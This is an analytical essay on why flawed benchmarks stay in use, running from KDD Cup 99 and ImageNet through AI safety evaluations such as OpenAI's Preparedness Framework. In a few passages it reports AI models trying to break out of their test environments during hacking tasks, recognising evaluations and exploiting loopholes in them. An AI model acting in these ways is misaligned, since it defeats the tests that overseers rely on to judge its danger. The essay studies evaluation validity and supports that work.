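If researchers value comparability, they should gather around a few datasets, and they do. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured this with records from Papers With Code, covering 133 tasks such as face recognition. For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. In the version they used, corrected for small samples, it is

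G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n(n − 1)x̄)

Here n is the number of datasets, xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, and x̄ is the average of those numbers. G is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. For example, if papers use one dataset 68 times and four others 8 times each, G is 0.60.

That was also the median for a task in 2020. After adjusting for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though it rose less in language processing. Across all tasks, datasets from 12 institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses they examined.

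The cause wasn't a shortage of new datasets. In the median task, datasets made specifically for that task accounted for 62.5% of the distinct datasets, but 57.8% of the papers used datasets borrowed from other tasks. *DataFinder* (Viswanathan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in about 17,500 papers. In each of the four fields it compared, more than half of the papers that used public data used at least one of the field's five most popular datasets. Nearly half of the robotics papers used the same dataset, KITTI.

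These figures show that researchers cluster around the same datasets, but not that comparability is the reason. Researchers may choose a famous dataset because it is good, it comes from a prestigious laboratory or they don't know any others. Koch and colleagues point out that some concentration is healthy, since a field has to study a benchmark closely to find out whether it is valid, and that some data, such as medical records, is available to only a few institutions. Concentration also doesn't imply that researchers keep using very old data. Viswanathan and colleagues found that the average dataset was about five years old when a paper used it, with a long tail of older ones. KDD Cup 99 was 16 years old in 2015, which was unusual even for a field that clusters.

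### Comparable in name only

Some researchers say they keep using old datasets for comparison. *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* says that researchers use certain "classic" datasets to compare new detectors with earlier ones, but acknowledges that results on them are "not entirely meaningful". An even clearer case is the time-series study that tested on an archive without its corrections so that its results would match earlier ones.

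For KDD Cup 99, however, the way researchers ran their tests counts against this explanation. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same test records, but in most of the journal articles, researchers ignored the official test set and drew their own samples from the training data. A researcher who cared about comparability would have used the official test set or one of the fixed sets in NSL-KDD.

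Perhaps many of these researchers thought that using the same dataset was enough to make their scores comparable with earlier ones. They could still print the scores side by side in a table, and readers who didn't check the details would have taken it as a fair comparison. If so, the lock-in was based on a mistake, because researchers kept using the dataset for a benefit that most of them weren't getting. Habit and the wish for a publishable result explain the same behaviour at least as well.

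### Little credit for looking after data

Academic researchers need to publish, and the easiest result to publish is often a new method that beats earlier ones. Koch and colleagues describe a good score on an established benchmark as a form of scientific capital, which people use to judge a researcher's work. Building a dataset takes a lot of time and labour but earns less recognition. Eriksson and colleagues likewise report that machine-learning researchers give work on data lower status than work on models. Maintaining a dataset is probably even less rewarding, since correcting labels doesn't usually lead to a new paper.

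These incentives also give researchers little reason to run a check that might spoil a good result. Arp and colleagues ran one such check on data that researchers had used to test Kitsune, an attack detector built from many small neural networks. The data recorded traffic on a small network of computers and household devices during a simulated attack. Arp and colleagues counted the packets in each ten-second window and raised an alarm if the number was unusually high or low. At low rates of false alarms, this method beat Kitsune. All the harmless activity in the recording seems to stop when the attack begins, so a change in traffic volume is enough to detect the attack. Kitsune's designers could have discovered this by trying a simple method first, but the finding would have weakened the case for their own detector.

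How researchers used KDD Cup 99 also fits this explanation. Most of the later articles tested on samples from the training data, where almost any method scores about 98%, rather than on the harder official test set. But people who didn't know the difference would do the same, so this doesn't prove that anyone was chasing a high score.

Muhammad (2026), in *Recurrent Biases and Fallacies in Dataset-Driven Intrusion Detection Research*, looked for errors of reasoning in how researchers choose and use such datasets. Muhammad applied a list of 20 biases and fallacies to intrusion detection studies published from 2020 to 2024, which used NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15, the two Canadian datasets and several others. Five kept recurring:

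- confirmation bias, or favouring evidence for what one already believes
- sampling bias, or relying on unrepresentative data
- the base-rate fallacy, or forgetting how rare attacks are
- cherry picking, or selecting favourable evidence
- hasty generalisation, or drawing broad conclusions from too little data

The list describes the errors better than it explains them. If a paper reports results only on a dataset where its method does well, the author may have tested it on five datasets and hidden the results from four, or may have tested it on only one because everyone else used that one. The published paper would look the same either way, so we would need the unpublished results, or a plan written before the experiments, to tell deliberate selection from carelessness.

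Researchers also have little incentive to publish critiques. They can submit a new method to any machine-learning conference, but a paper showing that an old result is wrong has no obvious venue. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes creating one. It also documents how unreliable conference reviewing can be. NeurIPS rejected the 2014 paper on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model on a larger one's outputs that later became very influential. ICLR at first rejected the paper that introduced Adam, now a standard method for training neural networks. If acceptance depends partly on luck, authors have good reason to avoid easy objections, such as a missing benchmark.

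### What reviewers ask for

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) write from experience in *The Benchmark Lottery* that every machine-learning researcher will eventually face a review complaining that the method "was not evaluated on X or Y dataset" or isn't the best on dataset Z. Over time, researchers drift towards safe choices. Once a benchmark is well established, reviewers may ask for results on it even if it doesn't suit the paper, which makes a broken benchmark hard to replace.

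Their main example is GLUE, a collection of language tasks. They checked every paper with more than 500 citations that proposed a way to improve pretrained language models, and all of them used GLUE. Seven of its eight tasks involve comparing pieces of text, which favours some model designs over others and may have little to do with understanding language in general. Another example is SNLI, which tests whether a program can tell if one sentence follows from another. Researchers showed that a program could often find the answer by reading only one of the two sentences, but the field regarded SNLI as nearly compulsory for work on the problem.

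The GLUE count shows that researchers agreed on a test, but it can't show that reviewers made them use it. Researchers may have chosen GLUE to compare their models with earlier ones. The sample also includes only highly cited papers, and papers that skipped GLUE may have been less likely to become highly cited.

Direct evidence of what reviewers ask for is mostly anecdotal. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) describes a case at a leading machine-learning conference where two reviewers still opposed a paper after its authors replied. They thought it lacked two experiments, a combination of two existing methods and a further study of the proposed method. The case shows that a missing experiment can put a paper at risk, but neither request was for a particular dataset. Some conferences, including ICLR, publish their reviews, so someone could count how often reviewers ask for a named benchmark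 and how often authors comply.

### Two fields, one dataset

Brugger's account of KDD Cup 99 describes something close to a natural experiment. Security researchers and data-mining researchers had the same dataset and could read the same critiques. By 2007, security reviewers were rejecting papers based only on the DARPA traffic, while data-mining publications still accepted papers that used KDD Cup 99. This difference suggests that the published facts alone did not determine whether researchers kept using the dataset.

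In the model, a reviewer's objection is a penalty for using the old dataset. If the penalty is more than 6, a researcher does better by leaving the old dataset even when everyone else still uses it, so the field no longer needs to coordinate. Security conferences seem to have imposed such a penalty, and papers at the leading ones had almost stopped using KDD Cup 99 by the early 2020s.

But the two fields differed in other ways. Security reviewers knew more about networks and were more likely to have heard of the flaws, so knowledge explains part of the difference. Security researchers could also record their own traffic more easily, an alternative that most data-mining researchers lacked. And leading conferences are more selective than the average journal. The comparison therefore supports the view that reviewing norms matter, but it can't separate their effect from that of expertise.

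The objections also had the drawback of staying in private reviews and conversations. When Brugger and a colleague tested Snort, an ordinary signature-based detector, on the DARPA traffic to find out what the data was still good for, security reviewers weren't interested. One asked whether there was "any interest to study the capacities of SNORT on such data", and another wrote that the paper would have had some value five years earlier. The reviewers were treating the matter as settled, but a data-mining researcher who looked up KDD Cup 99 would have found hundreds of papers that used it and no trace of the ones that security reviewers had turned away.

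This could easily happen with other datasets, because researchers often borrow them from other tasks. In the median computer vision task that Koch and colleagues studied, 71.9% of papers used borrowed datasets, but in language processing the figure was only 27.4%. People who borrow a dataset often don't read the literature where its faults are well known, and neither do their reviewers.

### The case for a common test

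Researchers have a good reason to want everyone to use the same benchmark: authors who choose their own tests can pick ones that make their methods look good. Dehghani and colleagues call this rigging the lottery, and say it is a risk in fields without agreed benchmarks, such as recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users.

They also show how much the choice of tasks can matter. SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, has eight tasks, so there are 70 ways to pick four of them. Using the scores of about 55 models, they worked out which model would rank first under each selection, and found that six different models could. An author with any of those six could therefore have published a table of four respectable tasks with their own model at the top, whereas a fixed set of tasks would have allowed only one winner.

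An author who has to use the standard set of tasks can't choose the tasks after seeing the results. The choice is still just as arbitrary, because someone decided which eight tasks to include, and a different eight might have favoured another model. Common tests also save work, as Koch and colleagues point out, because a well-funded laboratory can pay for the data once and everyone else can use it.

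This is a reason to have a common test, and it can justify keeping an imperfect one while the field agrees on a successor. It is a much weaker justification for how most researchers used KDD Cup 99. A common test limits an author's freedom to select a flattering result only if everyone uses the same records and scoring rule. An author who can draw a private sample from the training data, choose its size and decide whether to report false alarms has almost as much of that freedom as one with no standard dataset.

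## What results on a flawed dataset can still show

A researcher comparing two detectors on NSL-KDD may only need the better one to score higher, even if a score of 80% wouldn't hold on a real network. Tavallaee and colleagues defended NSL-KDD on these grounds, and this is the best general argument for continuing to use flawed data. If a flaw raises or lowers every system's score alike, the comparison is still valid even though none of the scores is right. Whether the argument works depends on what people conclude from the scores and whether the flaw does affect every system alike.

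### Ranking, level and threshold

People use scores to draw three kinds of conclusion. A ranking puts systems in order. A level is an estimate of how much a system can do, such as the share of attacks it would catch. A threshold is a mark that a system either reaches or doesn't, and a decision usually depends on it, as with the capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks.

Suppose that system A can solve 60% of a test's items by the ability the test is meant to measure, and system B can solve 50%. Suppose also that 30% of the items contain a shortcut, and that a system that has learned the shortcut gets all of those right. If its true ability is a, its score is then

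score = 0.3 + 0.7a

| Who uses the shortcut | A's score | B's score | Higher score | Reaches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 50% | A | Neither |
| Both | 72% | 65% | A | A |
| Only B | 60% | 65% | B | Neither |

If both systems use the shortcut, their ranking is correct, but both scores are too high and A passes a 70% threshold it should fail. If only B uses it, the ranking reverses, but both systems happen to fall on the correct side of the threshold, so a ranking isn't always the safest conclusion.

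The shortcut doesn't have to be common to reverse an order. If a and b are the true abilities of A and B, and only B uses the shortcut, B overtakes A when the share of items with the shortcut is more than

(a − b) / (1 − b)

That is 20% in this example. If A could solve only 52% of the items, 4% would be enough.

When both systems use the shortcut, a tester who knows how many items contain it can correct the scores. A's true level is (0.72 − 0.3) / 0.7 = 60%, and raising the pass mark to 79% would restore the intended threshold. But a system that ignored the shortcut and solved 75% of the items would then fail. The tester therefore also has to know which systems use the shortcut, and can't tell that from the scores alone.

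### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence that rankings can survive. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same test pictures for almost a decade, so the high scores might have reflected the tuning more than general ability. To check, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures. For ImageNet, they took pictures from the same photo-sharing site and a similar period, hired workers on the same platform to check the labels, and kept 10,000 pictures.

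The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%, and AlexNet's, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44%. The old and new scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

Each point gained on the old test therefore corresponded to a gain of slightly more than a point on the new one. If later models had only adapted to the old pictures, their advantage over earlier models should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly, so the accuracy level depended heavily on small decisions about which pictures to include.

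The models' ranking hardly depended on those decisions. The top model dropped to third and the fourth rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new pictures, with a margin of error of about one point.

For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset that differs much more from ImageNet. They chose 1,000 categories that don't appear in ImageNet and filled them with noisy pictures from the web, selected by caption without human labelling. They trained nine well-known model designs from scratch, with the same tuning budget for each. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although accuracies ran from about 40% to 60% instead of 57% to 85%. Landmark designs are easier to rank than near-equal ones, however, and Salaudeen and Hardt mention earlier work in which ImageNet rankings didn't carry over cleanly to some smaller, older datasets. They also warn against assuming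 that a benchmark with stable rankings is a valid measure of a model's capabilities.

Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) generalises from these results, arguing that rankings, not scores, are benchmarks' main contribution to science. But this is weaker support for KDD Cup 99 than it may seem. The new datasets changed the pictures and labels, which affected all the models in roughly the same way, but didn't remove a shortcut that only some models used.

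Simulated data can also rank systems correctly. *SHELF* (2026) presents a synthetic test for sorting library records by subject and reports that the test ranked 24 language models in much the same order as two collections of real texts did. The defence of NSL-KDD includes no such comparison with real data.

The limited evidence from the 1999 simulation is not encouraging. Mahoney and Chan's LERAD beat their one-byte detector both before and after they mixed in real traffic, so the simulated data ranked the two correctly. But the simulated results alone would have made a useless detector look nearly as good as a serious one.

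### Corrected tests that change the order

Other researchers have corrected or removed faulty items and then ranked the same systems again. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to find three kinds of flaw in 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, then compared the rankings of ten models with and without the flawed questions. The ranking did not change when they removed either the questions that appeared online or those with shortcuts in the answer choices. Removing badly written questions moved some models by up to two places. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from third to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth.

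The top three models had been within 1.3 points of each other, so a small change was enough to reorder them. Balepur and colleagues showed that removing the same number of questions at random had less effect. But the remaining questions may also have differed in content and difficulty, as *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) points out, so this doesn't prove the bad writing was responsible. Repairing each question and testing every model again would be better evidence.

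Correcting labels had a similar effect on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that earlier models got wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5% on the ImageNet half of the collection when the corrected labels also counted as right answers. When only the corrected labels counted, models in the top ten moved by up to two places.

Much larger changes are possible. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) examined tests in which a program turns an English question into a database query. In a 498-question sample of BIRD, a popular benchmark, 52.8% of the examples had errors. One question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query also counts kindergarten, so a program that wrote the correct query could be marked wrong.

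Jin and Zhu corrected 100 randomly chosen BIRD questions and reran 16 programs on them. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first, and other programs moved by as many as nine places. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With 16 programs, that is hard to distinguish from no relationship. Before the corrections, the ranking on those 100 questions agreed fairly well with the ranking on the full set of 1,534 (a correlation of 0.85), so the small number of questions isn't the main reason the rankings changed.

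Rankings are therefore most trustworthy when the systems are far apart and there are few errors. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which studies programs that identify which meaning a word has in a sentence, likewise notes that when the leading systems are within a point of each other, a few percent of wrong labels can decide the order. Most papers that propose a new method claim a small lead over the previous best, so the rankings that researchers most want to publish are often the ones that label errors could change.

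Large language models are harder to compare because some have had more practice at a benchmark's task than others. The ImageNet models all learned from the same training pictures, but companies train language models on different, mostly undisclosed text. Hardt warns that a worse model may score higher simply because it was better prepared for the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models ranked differently on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, but that the two rankings agreed much more closely after every model had a short round of training on each task. This suggests that unequal practice had distorted at least one of the original rankings, though it doesn't prove that the new order is right.

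### Catching attacks without counting false alarms

A dataset can also be useful for some measurements but not others. Brugger and Chow tested Snort on the DARPA traffic and found that, time-to-live values aside, the data could still be used to measure how well a detector catches attacks, but not how often it raises false alarms.

This makes sense for a detector like Snort, which compares traffic with descriptions of known attacks. It recognises an attack mostly from the attack's own packets, and Lincoln Laboratory ran actual attacks on its closed network. Its false alarms depend on the harmless traffic, which the laboratory simulated and never validated.

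This separation doesn't work for an anomaly detector, which catches an attack only if the attack stands out from the background. An unrealistic background therefore makes the detection rate unreliable too. That is why Mahoney and Chan could make their one-byte detector fail by changing only the background. Much of the research on KDD Cup 99 was about anomaly detection, and Brugger and Chow's result doesn't show that this research is sound.

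Thomas, Sharma and Balakrishnan (2008) offered another defence in *Usefulness of DARPA dataset for intrusion detection system evaluation*. They argued that if detectors still missed the old attacks in the data, it was too early to call the data obsolete, as critics had. They tested two anomaly detectors, PHAD and ALAD, along with Snort and a Cisco product, and concluded that the data was still useful.

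Their argument applies to a detector's failures, not its successes. A commercial detector that misses a famous ten-year-old attack has a problem, however artificial the surrounding traffic is. Catching the attack shows much less, because the detector's makers could have written a signature for it years earlier. PHAD's successes are weaker evidence still, since it found many of the attacks through the time-to-live artefact. Even a miss counts against a detector only if the attack really happened. In CIC-IDS2017, many of the flows labelled as web attacks contain no data from the attacker, so a detector isn't wrong to leave them unflagged.

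Other tests contain items that are informative only when a model fails them. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents edit computer games, an agent that does nothing passed some of the tasks, so passing those tasks is no evidence of skill. But real models failed three of them 9% to 22% of the time by breaking a game that already worked, so those three tasks can still detect that mistake. Another of these tasks was useless for comparison, because the 13 models passed it in all 208 attempts.

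### Tracking progress, checking software and teaching

A biased test can still measure improvement over time, just as bathroom scales that read two kilos too high can show whether someone is losing weight. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept ImageNet for this purpose because gains on it tend to go with gains on other image tasks. This use is not defensible when the flaw affects newer systems differently from older ones. If system B's next version learns the shortcut, its score rises from 50% to 65% even though its true ability stays at 50%.

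The usual worry with language models is that newer ones have seen the test. *OpenGameEval* checks for this by comparing 46 tasks published in October 2025 with 38 added in April 2026. If newer models had benefited from longer exposure to the older tasks, they should have improved more on those. Nine pairs of older and newer models showed no clear difference. But only the later tasks had published solutions, so exposure could have raised scores on both groups.

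Correcting a test's labels allows a more direct check for memorisation. A model that had memorised the wrong labels should score worse after the correction, because it would keep repeating the old mistakes. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* reports the opposite for GPT-5.5, which gained 190 correct answers and lost five on 211 items whose labels had changed. That is good evidence that the model hadn't memorised the wrong labels, though it can't show whether it had memorised labels that were right all along.

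**Checking that software still works.** A programmer who rewrites a classifier can run it on KDD Cup 99 to see whether it gives the same answers as before. The traffic doesn't need to be realistic for this, and published results for standard methods are available for comparison. But a detector that misses every probe and break-in still scores more than 93% on the test set, so a programmer who looked only at accuracy could overlook a bug that had disabled three of the four attack classes. It is also indefensible to publish the score as evidence that the method detects intruders, because it shows only that the code runs.

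KDD Cup 99 is handy for a first exercise in classification because it is free, labelled and loads in a few lines of code. Related datasets are even better for teaching people to find faults in data. *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) used the 1999 traffic to demonstrate a tool for understanding networks. The tool easily revealed known artefacts, such as the lack of damaged packets, and also showed extreme variation over time. Because others had already documented many of the faults, readers could judge whether the tool worked.

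Teaching with such data is defensible only if students learn about its flaws. Neither of UCI's pages for the dataset lists them, and a student who gets 98% on a class project may reasonably think the result is worth publishing.

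## Whether the history of datasets applies to safety evaluations

KDD Cup 99 lasted so long partly because many people shared it and nobody was responsible for it. Some safety evaluations are in the same position, which suggests an argument that they too will outlast their credibility:

1. People value safety evaluations partly because they can compare new results with earlier ones.
2. Critics find flaws in some of these evaluations and publish them.
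3. The people who choose the tests gain little by changing them.
4. Nobody has a duty to retire a flawed test.
5. Therefore some safety evaluations will stay in use after critics have discredited them.

At most, the argument gives a reason to expect that some discredited tests will stay in use for a long time. The original VQA was also a shared test with published flaws, and researchers moved on from it anyway. Whether the argument's premises are true depends on what developers do with test results, and OpenAI's procedure is a useful example.

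### How OpenAI decides that a model is dangerous

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold for weapons or cyberattacks needs strong safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" for either also needs them during development. A model reaches Critical for cyberattacks if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

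No benchmark measures this directly. OpenAI runs automated tests of related skills and decides in advance what score on each would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached the threshold, or ask for a closer investigation, such as a trial by outside experts. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

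A closer investigation can correct a test that exaggerates a model's ability, but if the tests understate that ability and every score stays below its threshold, the group may recommend no further action. The group has some protection against this error because it also considers how sound the tests are, and because OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

OpenAI applied the procedure to GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and on 1 September it gave its final judgement in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a similar test from 20 flaws that had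 become public more recently. Experts also tried the model on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found and exploited previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and released it two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. The threshold therefore led to delays and safeguards rather than a ban. OpenAI had promised in August to revise the framework, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but it judged Astra by the 2025 definition of Critical.

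The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High threshold for cyberattacks vague and the Critical one extremely high. It points out that models might give human attackers an enormous boost before they can automate attacks. Because the High threshold is about automation, even a perfect test for it would miss that boost.

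### Comparing one model with another

A threshold depends on whether a model can do something, which a developer can test without last year's scores. In principle, a developer could write a new test for every model.

But developers also make comparative claims. When OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, it cited results from tests it had also given to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One test gave the models very hard hacking tasks and recorded whether they tried to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried this in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

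Companies may also want to compare themselves with each other. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt "common limits" on their models. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model can compress text before its later training. A company would not cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, sees three drawbacks in using loss this way. If companies adopted such limits anyway, each would find it hard to change the measure alone.

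Even so, developers have less need to keep old tests for comparison than researchers had to keep old datasets. A company can run its previous model on a new test, as OpenAI did with Sol on its replacement for ExploitBench. Outsiders often can't, because they have no access to the models. Comparability is therefore a stronger reason to keep a public test used to compare companies than to keep a company's internal test.

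### Flaws in private tests

Anyone could download KDD Cup 99 and look for faults, but many safety evaluations are private. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

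Critics can examine public tests, and more outsiders are now seeing the private ones. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The premise that flaws get published is therefore reasonable for public tests but doubtful for private ones. An unpublished flaw can mislead a test's owner just as badly as a published one.

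### What a developer gains from its tests

AI companies compete on benchmark scores and spend heavily to raise them. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. San Joaquin and colleagues argue that a company has little incentive to drop a benchmark that makes its models look superior. Changing tests interrupts leaderboards, undermines the company's earlier claims and complicates its public messages. The people who built the test may also resist the change to protect their work and reputations.

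Safety evaluations might be an exception, because a company could suffer badly if it misjudges a dangerous model and an accident follows. That gives it a reason to want accurate results, even when they are expensive. For example, OpenAI replaced a doubtful test of Astra, and the new results supported a decision that brought delays and extra safeguards.

The strength of this reason probably depends on the direction of the flaw. If contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is, the developer can avoid a false alarm by replacing the test. A perfect score on a test of dangerous abilities also doesn't help a company argue that its model is safe. But if a test makes a model look safer than it is, replacing it means spending money to learn something unwelcome. We can't learn much about that situation from the ExploitBench case, because the doubt there was whether an alarming score was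 too high.

Eriksson and colleagues mention evidence that scores on safety benchmarks rise strongly with models' general ability. This gives companies another reason to keep using such benchmarks, because they can present ordinary improvements in their models as progress on safety, which critics call safetywashing.

### Responsibility for a shared test

San Joaquin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no regulation required anyone to reassess whether benchmarks were still valid, but the rules are changing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most such efforts are voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. In its framework,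 OpenAI also commits to reassessing its evaluations as needed.

These duties concern a company's own models and testing. They don't obviously make anyone responsible for a public test that a dozen companies and hundreds of researchers use. A company can quietly stop using such a test and leave everyone else to discover its flaws. The premise that nobody has a duty to retire a test is therefore more plausible for shared evaluations than for internal ones.

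### Reasons to expect faster turnover

Models now improve so quickly that many tests may become too easy before they can become entrenched. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking challenges in August 2025, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

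Saturation doesn't always end a test's use. Researchers kept publishing near-perfect scores on KDD Cup 99 for years. A developer that wants to show its model is not dangerous has a better reason to replace a saturated test, because it needs one that the model can still fail. But saturation removes sound tests as well as flawed ones, and a harder test built the same way as a flawed one may have the same flaw.

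Replacing a test is also easy in one respect, because developers can run a new benchmark on existing models immediately, as San Joaquin and colleagues point out. In the switching model, this makes it easier to report results on both the old test and the new one. Writing a good new test can still be expensive, especially if it needs experts or previously unseen software flaws.

Few organisations have to agree to change a safety evaluation. About a dozen companies have safety frameworks, whereas the users of KDD Cup 99 were scattered across dozens of journals. A company can change an internal test on its own. Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) recorded in the change log of the model's system card, which reports its safety tests, that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and published Astra's results on the new versions. A journal would take much longer to publish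 a correction.

Safety researchers also have many alternatives. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey in which about 46% of the relevant safety benchmarks dated from 2023, and another 15 datasets appeared in the first two months of 2024. However, researchers in older fields also had many datasets and still concentrated on a few.

### Reasons to expect slower turnover or greater harm

Researchers who used KDD Cup 99 could choose their samples, but they hadn't made the dataset. AI developers often write the tests themselves, run them and decide which results to publish. Most of the evaluations in the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are the company's own, and some are by the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an independent safety laboratory.

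The choice of test items can decide how models score. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng et al., 2025) gives a hypothetical example of two equally good models that each solve half of all tasks. A test made only of tasks that the first solves and the second fails would give them 100% and 0%. The paper adds that private tests reduce contamination but leave their owner in sole control of the items and the scoring.

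Thresholds can make a small flaw expensive. Suppose that 30% of the items in a hacking test are broken, so that no model can pass them, and that a score of 60% would prompt a closer investigation. If a is the share of working items that a model can solve, then

score = 0.7a

Suppose a company adds safeguards to any model that scores at least 60% on a safety evaluation, but 30% of the items are broken and no model can solve them. A model that can solve 80% of the working items scores 56% and stays below the threshold. To reach it, a model must solve about 86% of them. The broken items would lower every model's score by the same proportion without changing the ranking, so a researcher who only wanted to compare models might never notice them. In a safety decision, they could lead the company to release a model without the safeguards it needs.

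Rules could also keep a discredited benchmark in use. If a law or standard names a particular benchmark, a company that stops using it may break the rule, even if everyone agrees it is bad. This is still mostly a future risk. The provisions of the EU's AI Act that Eriksson and colleagues list refer to benchmarks in general and leave room to choose better ones.

Unlike the older datasets, a safety evaluation can become invalid without changing, because the next model recognises it as a test. The artefacts in the 1999 network traffic were there from the start. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Critics would therefore have to show the flaw again for each new model, and a developer could plausibly reply that the old criticism doesn't apply to its latest one.

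### Six signs of lock-in

If safety evaluations do follow the pattern of the old datasets, we should be able to observe it.

| Sign of lock-in | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| People keep using a test after someone has published a refutation | They stop within a few model releases, or use it only for purposes that the flaw doesn't affect |
| A repaired version exists, but people don't adopt it | New reports use the repaired version, perhaps alongside the old one for a while |
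| Derivative datasets inherit the flaw | Their makers check for the flaw and remove it |
| Readers or reviewers demand results on the old test | They accept reports without it, or object when a report relies on it |
| Rules or standards name the test | They describe the ability to measure and leave the choice of test open, or include a way to replace it |
| No one announces the test's retirement | Its makers or main users tell people to stop, in a place where new users will see it |

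These signs aren't equally informative. Continued use may reflect habit or work that was already under way when the critique appeared, so a fair count would leave out reports from the first few months afterward. Demands from readers or reviewers are closer to direct evidence of lock-in, because they mean a developer would lose something by switching alone. The lack of a retirement notice is weak evidence, since people also stop using tests without announcing it. A notice doesn't prove that use has ended either, as DukeMTMC's derivatives showed.

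A test's disappearance can also mislead, since a company might drop it because critics discredited it or because its newest model did badly on it. Dropping a test is evidence against lock-in only if the company does so after the critique and reports something better in its place. Outsiders can see hardly any of the six signs for private tests, so they can learn very little from not seeing them.

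## Evidence from alignment evaluations: truthfulness, refusal and agent behaviour

Many alignment evaluations are public, so outsiders can check them for the six signs of lock-in. Critics have published detailed objections to well-known tests of whether models tell the truth and whether they refuse harmful requests. More recently, they have examined tests of agents, models that can use tools and act on their own.

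*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 of them (81%) test only for known kinds of harm. In 166 (79%), the main result is a pass or fail rate, which doesn't distinguish mild failures from disastrous ones. These limits don't discredit a benchmark, because its results can still support a narrow conclusion. But only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) come with a statement of which risks they leave out, so users of the rest could easily read too much into a good score.

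### Answering TruthfulQA without the question

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) is probably the best-known test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance, that some people would get wrong because of a misconception. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for humans. The largest models were generally the least truthful, which Lin and colleagues had expected because models learn popular misconceptions from human text.

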